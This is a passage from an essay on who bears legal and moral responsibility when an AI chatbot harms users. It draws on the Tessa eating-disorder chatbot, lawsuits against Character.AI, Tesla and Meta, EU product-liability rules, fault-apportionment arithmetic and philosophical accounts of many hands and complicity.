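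Open-source systems are exempt from the AI Act unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice, or fall under its transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people, so the main duty of an open-source chatbot's provider would be to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Companies that supply parts for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs, but this duty does not apply to those who publish open-source parts other than general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk chatbot from a university's open-source code must therefore meet its own obligations without any guarantee of help from the people who understand the code best.

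### The two engineers in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas personally, as well as Character.AI, the company they had founded. According to her complaint, they had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the company's language model. The court never decided whether engineers can be liable for what they design.

The two men argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but relied on an exception for owners who treat a company as their alter ego. To use it, she had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. She alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety procedures and left a shell behind when they returned to Google.

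Judge Conway found that these allegations could conceivably support the exception. In May 2025 she refused to dismiss the engineers from the case, but allowed them to raise the objection again after Garcia had had 90 days to gather evidence. The engineers had also argued that Garcia did not allege that either of them took part in or directed any negligence. Conway answered in a footnote that if she had jurisdiction over them, it was because the company's acts counted as theirs. She did not consider whether their engineering work alone could make them liable.

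Shazeer renewed the objection. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) cited her 8 September response opposing it. The court seems not to have ruled on it before the January 2026 settlement. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement included both engineers.

Other claimants have named individuals. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*, from the same month, lists both engineers as defendants. Florida's suit against OpenAI seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Such claims matter more when a company cannot pay. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have asked for protections for children and consumers in any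 sale of its business, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

The alter-ego argument would not work against academics who own no part of the vendor. A claimant would have to rely on the ordinary rule that people are liable for their own negligence even when they act for an employer. Since the employer is usually liable as well, the claimant would probably sue the universities, which have more money than the academics. Washington University and Stanford are private, so they could not claim the immunity that protects many state universities.

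### Deterrence and professional malpractice

The risk of such lawsuits could discourage useful research, especially with the people who need it most. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* tested a rule-based chatbot that offers a 30-minute session to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. Its users are already ill, so some may get worse whatever the chatbot tells them, and a claimant could blame the session. A cautious university lawyer might advise the team to study healthier volunteers, or to leave such chatbots to companies that publish less about their failures. Chan and colleagues' frank list of bad replies helps other designers, but a lawyer suing Chan's team could also use it as evidence.

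Exempting designers entirely would be worse, because they may be the only people who understand the risks. Fitzsimmons-Craft could tell from Maxwell's screenshots that something was generating new text, while Cass's founder was still talking about bad actors. A lighter obligation would preserve most of the benefit of research. Designers could be responsible for the version they released, their claims about it, and telling others about the risks they knew of, but not for changes others made without telling them.

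Courts would still need a standard for judging the designers' own work. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, considers whether courts should hold AI developers to the malpractice standard used for doctors and lawyers. A court can find a whole industry careless in an ordinary negligence case, but in a malpractice case it normally asks whether the defendant met the standards of competent members of the profession, who may disagree about the best method. Choi thinks the malpractice standard suits conventional software development, where society depends on the software and experts disagree about how to make it safe.

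Choi does not think AI developers have earned the same treatment yet. Society can more easily do without their services, and their methods may converge enough for courts to set uniform standards. He therefore favours strict liability for AI in the near term. Later, courts could use ordinary negligence where experts agree and malpractice where the work still depends on professional judgment.

Choi's scheme would probably treat the two parts of Tessa differently. The scripted course resembles conventional software, so a court would apply a malpractice standard and compare the researchers with other competent designers, while Cass would face strict liability for the generated answers. The researchers would probably meet that standard for the scripts, since they read transcripts every month and corrected the problems they found. The standard is harder to apply to the handover, because academics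 have little settled custom on what to demand when a company takes over their chatbot. If most teams demand nothing, a malpractice standard would excuse a team that did the same. Ordinary negligence would suit the handover better, because a court could decide that the usual practice was not careful enough.

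## How is the bill divided when several parties are liable?

Suppose a user relapses after following a chatbot's advice. She sues the chatbot's vendor, the nonprofit that offered it and the researchers' university, and wins against all three. Her losses come to $900,000. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the nonprofit and 20% on the university, but the vendor is bankrupt and pays nothing. American states disagree about whether the user or the other defendants should bear the vendor's $450,000 share.

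### When the vendor cannot pay

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the damages. The nonprofit pays $270,000, the university pays $180,000, and the user does not recover the other half. Florida follows this rule in most negligence cases, including those over defective products.

Under joint and several liability, which Delaware and Massachusetts have kept, the user can collect the whole $900,000 from any one defendant. She would probably choose the university, which is likely to have the most money. The university could then claim contribution from the others for whatever it paid beyond its own share.

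How much the university recovers depends on the state's contribution rules. If the court spreads the vendor's share over the parties that can pay, the nonprofit owes the university $540,000 and the university bears $360,000. If the nonprofit owes only its own 30%, the university recovers $270,000 and bears $630,000, or 70% of the loss, although it was only 20% at fault. Massachusetts divides contribution equally, regardless of degrees of fault. The university could also file a claim in the vendor's bankruptcy, but if creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, it would recover only $45,000 on a $450,000 claim.

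Other states reallocate the missing share before anyone pays. The nonprofit has 30 of the remaining 50 points of fault, so it pays three-fifths of the loss, or $540,000, and the university pays $360,000. The user still recovers the full loss, and neither defendant has to pay everything and then seek the other's share. Connecticut uses a version of this rule.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress. If $300,000 of the user's loss is economic and $600,000 is non-economic, she collects $600,000 in total. If she could show that the nonprofit was strictly liable as one of Tessa's makers, it could owe the full $900,000, because California courts do not split non-economic losses among companies that supplied the same defective product.

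| Rule | Nonprofit bears | University bears | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint for economic losses only (one-third of the total) | $360,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $540,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several | Up to $900,000 at first | Up to $900,000 at first | $900,000 |

The second row assumes that the nonprofit and the university share the economic losses in proportion to their fault.

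Some states use a threshold. In Illinois, a defendant with less than 25% of the fault owes only its own share of losses other than medical bills, but a defendant with 25% or more can owe the full amount. The nonprofit in the example could therefore owe much less if it persuaded the jury to lower its share from 30% to 24%. In Texas, a defendant usually has to carry more than 50% of the fault before it can owe more than its own share, so none of the three defendants would.

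If the nonprofit settles early for $100,000, some states with joint liability subtract that amount from what the other parties owe, leaving $800,000. Other states subtract the nonprofit's 30% share of the fault, or $270,000, leaving $630,000. The user then loses the $170,000 difference between that share and the settlement.

Joint liability also does little for the user if other rules limit what the solvent defendants must pay. In Massachusetts, the $20,000 cap on damages against charities usually applies to a private university as well as the nonprofit. With the vendor bankrupt, she might collect about $40,000 from the other two, even though each is in principle liable for the whole loss.

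### How juries have set the percentages

Under the Restatement (Third), jurors dividing responsibility should consider how each party created the risk, including whether it knew of the danger, and how strongly its conduct is connected to the harm. If Cass added generated answers without telling NEDA, both factors support assigning most of the responsibility to Cass. But jurors have no formula for converting these factors into each party's share, although philosophers have proposed some.

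In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

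In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Reuters (2025) reported that Tesla's share was about $42.6 million and that McGee will not pay his. The claimants therefore go without about $86 million of their compensation, less whatever McGee paid in the settlement. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which the percentages did not reduce, bringing its total to about $243 million.

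The jurors had to compare one driver's carelessness with design decisions that affected many cars. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and done more to keep them attentive. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The jury could accept much of Tesla's argument about McGee and still find that a better design would have helped.

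The division would have mattered even more if McGee had been the plaintiff. Under comparative fault, a court reduces a claimant's damages by her own share of the blame, and most states award nothing once that share passes about half. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, who would have collected nothing in most states if a jury had divided fault this way. A chatbot vendor could try a similar argument against a user who ignored a disclaimer. A jury should be slow to accept it in a case like Tessa's, because an illness that makes a user likely to follow the advice is not carelessness.

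The percentages could also affect the punitive damages. Tesla argued that Florida caps these at three times the compensation left after the reduction for the driver's fault. That cap would be about $128 million, compared with $387 million if it were based on the full $129 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and other industry groups filed in July, calls heavy liability for obvious human error an "innovation tax". This objection is stronger against the punitive damages than against the compensation, because the jury had already assigned two-thirds of the compensation to the driver.

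In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury had to divide responsibility between two companies whose products had harmed the same person. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that Instagram and YouTube were designed to hook her. As SCOCAblog explains, the judge had dismissed her product liability claims, holding that social media platforms are services, so the jury considered only negligence.

Jurors found on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta that the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it had failed to warn of the danger, and that each failing was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. They also found YouTube liable. A separate *Verdict Form* on damages required them to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with no line for anyone else.

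*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. According to MLex, Meta owed $2.1 million of the $3 million in compensation and YouTube owed $900,000, and the jury awarded the same amounts again in punitive damages. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than required.

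Meta's 70% is its share of the responsibility divided among the companies on the form, not its share of everything that caused K.G.M.'s difficulties. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, and the defence blamed troubles in her family, according to the Daily Journal, but the form had no line for the other companies or her relatives. Jurors who thought these other causes mattered could take them into account when setting damages or deciding whether each company was a substantial factor, but not in the percentages. If the Miami jury had used a form like this, it would have had to assign 100% to Tesla.

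Which parties the verdict form names can therefore matter as much as the evidence about any one of them. In a state with several-only liability, Cass would want the form to include NEDA, the university and any upstream developer, even those the user had not sued. Each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to an absent party would reduce what Cass owed, and the user might never recover that money.

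In June 2026, the judge refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube had appealed by mid-July (KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

Neither jury divided fault among organisations that had built one system together. The *Special Verdict Form* from a suit over Walter Huang's death after a 2018 Tesla crash is a closer model, because it has separate lines for Tesla and Caltrans, California's road agency. Tesla settled the case in 2024, before a jury could assign shares of fault.

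### Shared liability in the European Union

The European Union's new product liability directive puts much less of this risk on the injured person. Article 12 allows all parties liable under the directive for the same damage to be held jointly and severally liable. If the nonprofit in the example counts as a manufacturer, it could owe the full $900,000 when the vendor is bankrupt. Article 14 gives it a right to recover from the other liable parties, but national law determines how much.

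The university might not have to share that bill. Article 12 applies only to parties liable under the directive, and researchers are probably not liable under it if they neither made the defective part nor put their name on the product. If they were liable for negligence instead, whether they had to share the loss with the nonprofit would depend on national law.

Under Article 13, a defendant cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Vienna in 2027, and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, but could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. A chatbot vendor likewise could not reduce a user's compensation by blaming, as Rauws did at first, other people who had tried to trick the system. The user's own fault can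 still reduce or eliminate her compensation.

Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from limiting what a liable party owes the injured person under the directive. Neither a cap in a chatbot's terms of use nor a national law that worked like the Massachusetts cap for charities would therefore limit such a claim.

A company that builds a supplier's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from the supplier if the software proves defective. Article 12 of the directive makes this waiver binding if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Under EU rules, such an enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group cannot use a small subsidiary to qualify.

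Suppose a hospital-software company builds a start-up's message classifier into its chatbot and signs such a waiver. If the classifier misses a warning sign and a patient is harmed, the software company pays her and cannot recover the money from the start-up. But the waiver does not bind the patient, who could still sue the start-up.

If every liable party is insolvent, Article 8 allows member states to compensate victims from a special fund, but does not require them to set one up.

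### What contracts change

Contracts between the organisations can determine who ends up paying for the user's injury. A contractual indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. If Cass had promised NEDA an indemnity for harm from generated answers, NEDA could have recovered everything it paid the user, whereas contribution would return only what it paid beyond its own share. American courts sometimes order indemnity without a contract when one party is liable but did nothing wrong. A nonprofit that was strictly liable only because its name was on the chatbot might qualify. But neither kind of indemnity helps much if the vendor is bankrupt.

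Vendors also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped its liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa, so a cap like this in its contract with Cass could have left NEDA with no claim. Such a cap is bad for a charity, because the harm a chatbot can do to a vulnerable user does not depend on its price.

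The same OpenAI terms required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about the applications they built. In return, OpenAI mainly promised to cover claims that its services infringed intellectual property, which would not help with a personal injury claim. If Cass had built its feature on a model supplied under such terms and an injured user had sued the model's developer, Cass could have had to pay the developer's bill as well as its own. Terms like these shift the cost towards the company closest to the user, which may also be the smallest.

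Disclaimers work better between businesses than against injured people. If a vendor supplies a chatbot "as is", a customer may be unable to claim that it broke an implied promise of quality. But under the Restatement (Third), a disclaimer does not defeat a product liability claim for physical injury from a new product. A disclaimer is more likely to hold if a court treats the chatbot as a service, though courts are often reluctant to enforce one when someone has been physically hurt.

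A nonprofit could protect itself by asking for an uncapped indemnity that covers personal injury and any changes the vendor makes without approval. The university could ask for the same when it hands over its design. Both should require the vendor to carry insurance that backs the indemnity, since a small company may be unable to pay $900,000 from its own funds.

### Insurance that excludes AI

Insurers have begun to exclude the risk that such insurance would need to cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI from general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that a charity might rely on if someone is hurt. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, which applies to professional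 liability and some other policies.

Under an exclusion limited to generative AI, a deployer could lose its cover because of a change made by its vendor. The original Tessa would probably have remained covered, because people had written all its replies. Once a vendor adds generated answers, an injury caused by one of them could be excluded, leaving a nonprofit that knew nothing about the upgrade to pay the user from its reserves. Under the broader wording, even the original Tessa might be excluded, because it used an algorithm to classify users' messages.

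An exclusion in the vendor's insurance policy can also increase what the other defendants pay. A vendor without cover is more likely to go bankrupt, and in a state with joint liability the nonprofit and the university then have to pay its half of the loss.

In Maryland, a charity's immunity depends on its insurance, so an exclusion in the nonprofit's policy could leave the user even worse off. The charity could argue that it remains immune for injuries its policy does not cover, and the user might recover nothing from it.

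## If everyone contributed a part, is anyone to blame?

A jury that divides fault by percentages assumes there is fault to divide, but several parties can each do something excusable and together cause a result that nobody would defend. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome.

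Thompson thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility because they ignored what particular people did. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official had helped cause the result and had acted voluntarily, and to judge any excuses on those points.

### From government to software

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which describes it as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm from software. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer itself, and the industry's practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them in its terms of service.

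*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum et al., 2022) argues that machine learning has made the problem of many hands worse. Developers often start from a model that another company trained, and that model is already the work of many people. A supplier that never made clear what its model was suitable for may share the blame for a bad use of it. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet.

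The Tessa case partly supports them. Once Rauws acknowledged the upgrade, it was fairly clear which part of the system had produced the calorie advice. The public still does not know who agreed to that feature or who knew about it, and no technical tool would have shown that.

### An excuse for everyone

Philosophers usually set five conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. The person must be a moral agent, able to understand and act on moral reasons. They must also have contributed to the outcome, done something wrong, known or been able to find out what might happen, and been free to act differently. Anyone who fails one condition has an excuse. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided.

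Everyone connected with Tessa can claim one of these excuses. Tessa generated the harmful sentences, but a chatbot is not a moral agent. The researchers can say they contributed to the calorie advice only remotely, in that Tessa would not have existed without them. NEDA says it did not know about the upgrade. Cass did know, so its best defence is that it did nothing wrong, because the contract allowed the change and the answers drew on authoritative sources. A Cass engineer who switched the feature on under instructions could say they were not really free to refuse. Yet it was plainly wrong for a charity's chatbot to give dieting advice to people at risk of eating disorders.

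Someone can have an excuse and still be to blame. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On its definition, the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for an outcome but not any individual member, which leaves a real gap in responsibility.

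Other situations are easily mistaken for this one. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands* describes a hypothetical new fire-resistant material. One person studies the material, another designs firefighters' clothing from it, a fire brigade's director commissions the clothing, and a fourth person is in charge of cleaning it. Contact with washing powder makes the material carcinogenic, and an employee dies of cancer. The course concludes that nobody is individually responsible. But if none of the four could have foreseen the reaction, the group does not seem responsible either, and the death was an accident. If somebody should have tested the material with washing powder, that person is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility.

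The dispute over whether Cass told NEDA about the upgrade is not a gap of this kind either, because one of their excuses fails whichever account is right. The public lacks the evidence to say which one.

A responsibility gap would require both organisations to have behaved reasonably. Perhaps the contract let Cass make "improvements", and both sides honestly misunderstood each other, with Cass thinking this included generated answers and NEDA thinking it meant small repairs. Even then, Cass knew that Tessa was sending vulnerable people unreviewed answers, and NEDA had received the October 2022 complaint. The gap in Tessa's case is therefore small, if there is one.

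### Blaming each party for its own failing

Thompson addresses the problem by looking for specific failings. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) includes the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage, but it is easier to identify who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

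Particular people must also have made specific decisions about Tessa. Somebody at Cass decided to switch on generated answers for an eating-disorder charity, and somebody decided what to tell NEDA. Somebody at NEDA passed on Ostroff's screenshots, apparently without asking the researchers where the reply had come from.

Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be to blame without having foreseen exactly what a subordinate would do, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should guard against them. Software updates often introduce new problems, so NEDA should have planned for a bad update even if it did not expect this one.

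Blaming individuals fairly requires investigators who are willing to name them. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for avoiding this. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", so a reformer cannot tell whose job to change. NEDA has published even less about what went wrong with Tessa.

Thompson accepts the serious objection that, on this approach, the individual failings may seem too small for the harm. Suppose a user had died after following Tessa's advice. Not asking a follow-up question in October is a minor lapse, and several minor lapses together may still not seem to account for a death.

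The objection loses some force because liability need not be proportional to blame. A NEDA manager who forgot to ask a question might deserve only mild criticism, even if NEDA had to pay the family a large sum. But even under Thompson's approach, some people would still feel that nobody had fully answered for the death.

### Blaming the group

One option is to place the remaining blame on the group itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. These organisations have a procedure for forming judgements and acting on them, and those judgements can differ from what any member thinks.

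Suppose the three members of a charity's board agree that their chatbot should stay online only if the vendor tests its updates, the users are at low risk, and a recent complaint was a one-off. The board votes on each point separately.

| | Vendor tests its updates | Users are at low risk | Complaint was a one-off | Keep the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
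| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board's majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every board member privately thinks the chatbot should be removed, but each point in its favour passes by two votes to one, so the board keeps it. If the chatbot then harms someone, each member can say that the decision went against their own judgement. Pettit calls this a problem of no hands, because the group seems responsible but no individual member does.

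Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are hasty. In this example, the members could see what their votes would lead to. Any of them could have asked for a final vote on whether to keep the chatbot, and the board would have voted unanimously to remove it. They are to blame for not asking, unless the charity's rules prevented it.

Blaming only the group also creates problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the question of how to blame a group for harm that only a few members caused without being unfair to the rest. Thompson argues that if organisations alone are responsible, then either all their members are equally to blame or none is, whatever each one did. Thompson does not object to fining or suing an organisation, as long as that does not end the search for the individuals responsible.

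List and Pettit's theory applies to the individual organisations behind Tessa, but not to the partnership as a whole. Cass has a chief executive and NEDA has a board, so each can make a decision and answer for it. But nothing in the public record suggests that Cass, NEDA and the researchers had a joint committee, a shared vote or any other way of deciding together what Tessa should say. Without one, the partnership could not have decided to add generated answers, so it is not an agent that can be blamed for adding them.

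Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that a group without a shared aim can matter morally if its members could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. Cass, NEDA and the researchers seem to fit, since they had already worked together on the trial version and could have arranged a call. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* raises a strong objection to blaming such loose collections. If each member is at fault for failing to cooperate, then each is responsible, and calling the collection responsible too adds nothing. Blaming the collection could also be unfair to a member who tried to organise the others.

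### Blaming people who joined a common project

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in a shared project that does wrong or causes harm, even if their own contribution made no difference. On his view, someone who helps plan a bombing raid is still accountable even if the city would have burned without them. This account does not require the group itself to be an agent.

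Kutz's theory is hard to apply to Tessa's calorie advice, which worked against the common project everyone involved had joined, preventing eating disorders. The researchers had joined to deliver a scripted course, so blaming them for the generated answers would make people complicit in whatever a partner later did without telling them. The argument is stronger against NEDA if it knew about the upgrade, because it would then have been taking part in a service that included generated answers. If it did not know, Kutz's theory adds little to the blame NEDA already deserves for its own failings.

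Kutz's theory also has trouble with people who share no project. *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Saving him would have taken two people. It seems fair to be indignant with all three over his death, although no single person's indifference explains it. Tessa is an easier case. NEDA could remove the chatbot without anyone's help and Cass could presumably switch off its own feature, so neither can say that acting alone would have been useless.

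Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI tends to leave too many people responsible rather than too few. Kiener is concerned with who owes the victim an answer, and a person can owe one without being at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

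Helping to cause a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up in clear conditions, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip combine, and Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash.

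By this standard, Cass and NEDA both owe an injured user an explanation, even if one of them proves blameless. The researchers' obligation is less certain, because their duty to guard against harmful replies may have ended when they handed over the course. Fitzsimmons-Craft explained publicly what the team had and had not built, which is probably most of what the researchers could offer. The practical weakness of this approach is that when several parties owe an answer, each can use its answer to blame another, as Rauws did with the contract and Thompson of NEDA did with the missing notice.

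### What people in the chain think is their job

These theories can assign blame after a harm, but they do not explain why organisations full of well-meaning people fail to prevent it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

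Interviewees placed responsibility on different people, depending on where they worked. One person near the start of the supply chain compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

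Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a developer can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes it possible to build large systems, since nobody could think about all of one at once, but it also encourages developers to treat the people affected by their software as someone else's responsibility.

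The study is small, and the researchers recruited some of the participants through their own contacts. It describes how developers think about responsibility but doesn't measure how often their attitudes lead to harm. Still, leaving the final check to the client, as the translation engineer would, is safe only if the client knows it has to do the checking. NEDA, which called Tessa "moderated", may have assumed that checking was Cass's job.

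Even people who want to take responsibility often cannot see enough of the system to do so. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what each party can see its "accountability horizon". Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that this matters for regulators, who tend to assume that a single party controls the system when often none does.

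*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example involving system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions but see only their own. If Cass had used another company's model, that company's instructions might have affected how Tessa talked about weight, and neither Cass nor NEDA could have read them.

Reed and colleagues give further reasons why warnings don't reach the organisation that uses a system. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk comes only from combining parts that are harmless separately. The calorie advice may have been such a risk if Cass built its feature on a sound general-purpose model.

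The chains are also large. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the relationships among about 9,700 organisations that develop, supply or use AI. They warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build and deploy a system together, and consider such maps a necessary step towards accountability. But public documents leave out private deals, so NEDA probably could not have learned from such a map whose model Cass was using, if Cass was using someone else's.

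### Blaming whoever left prevention to nobody

If each party assumes another is checking the system, the most important failing may be that nobody assigned the job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats dispersed responsibility as one of the ways AI supply chains cause harm. It stresses that people create these chains and could design them differently. It also separates four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it.

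NEDA could stop the harm by taking the Tessa chatbot down, but only Cass could correct its software. Nobody has announced any compensation. Prevention was the easiest task to neglect because both organisations had to cooperate on it.

Thompson favours a similar solution for governments. After a disaster, investigators should identify what went wrong in the organisation's structure and then make particular people responsible for overseeing it. If the structure fails again, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed.

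These overseers need to be independent. The agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster was also supposed to promote the industry, and promotion tended to crowd out regulation. If Cass alone checked its own upgrade, it had a similar conflict, because it had a commercial interest in offering a more capable chatbot. A specialist who answered to NEDA or the researchers would have been a better judge of whether the new answers were safe.

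One objection is that if nobody assigned the duty of prevention, it may be just as hard to say who should have assigned it as to say who is to blame for the harm. Thompson acknowledges that people who look for the designers of a faulty structure often find too many of them, each with too little responsibility. This answer is therefore mainly about who should prevent future harm.

The objection is weaker for a small partnership than for a government. Probably only a few people negotiated the arrangement between Cass and NEDA, and any of them could have asked who would read Tessa's replies after the launch. Someone needed to check the replies whether or not Cass announced its changes, so the dispute over the upgrade doesn't affect this point.

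### The moral crumple zone

Naming an overseer can also go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

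One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over suddenly without reliable airspeed readings.

The nearest human is sometimes at fault. George McGee, the Tesla driver in Key Largo, was looking for his phone, and the jury had good reason to blame him. Elish's idea would have applied better if the jury had blamed only him and ignored the design of Autopilot.

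Tessa had no human operator to absorb the blame, so some of it fell on the people who reported the problem. Rauws spoke of bad actors, and NEDA's head of communications accused Maxwell of lying. AIhub adds that people in a crumple zone also do much of the work that keeps an automated system reliable, while the system gets the credit. Ostroff and Maxwell did that work for Tessa, without pay, by finding harmful replies that Cass and NEDA had missed.

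NEDA was in a similar position as an organisation. Its name was on the website, so it was the obvious target for public anger, although Cass controlled the software. But NEDA had much more power than a pilot in a failing aircraft, since it could test Tessa or take it down at any time.

A charity that appoints someone to watch its chatbot should avoid creating a new crumple zone. A volunteer who reads a small sample of messages will probably miss the rare harmful ones, but will be easy to blame when one hurts somebody. Whoever has the job needs enough time to do it properly, advance notice of updates, and the authority to switch the chatbot off.

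### Which answers reach each party

Cass is the most directly to blame for specific failings. It chose to give generated answers to a vulnerable audience, and it could see the messages. Because Cass was capable of making that choice as an organisation, people can blame the company as well as whoever approved the upgrade. Its best defence would be to show that it told NEDA plainly about the feature and tested it well, but it has published no evidence of either.

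NEDA is to blame for how little it did after October 2022, and it shares the blame with Cass if neither organisation arranged for anyone to check Tessa's replies. NEDA is complicit in the upgrade only if it knew about it.

The researchers are mostly not to blame, because the project they joined was different from the one Cass later ran. At most, they are to blame for handing Tessa over without arranging oversight, if they did that. An upstream developer, if there was one, is even harder to blame, unless it knew what kind of charity was using its model.

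## Can shares of blame be calculated?

Cass may deserve more blame than NEDA, but that does not establish how much more. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed formulas to put numbers on such comparisons. The formulas start with what each party caused, and some then account for what it believed.

### Finding the causes

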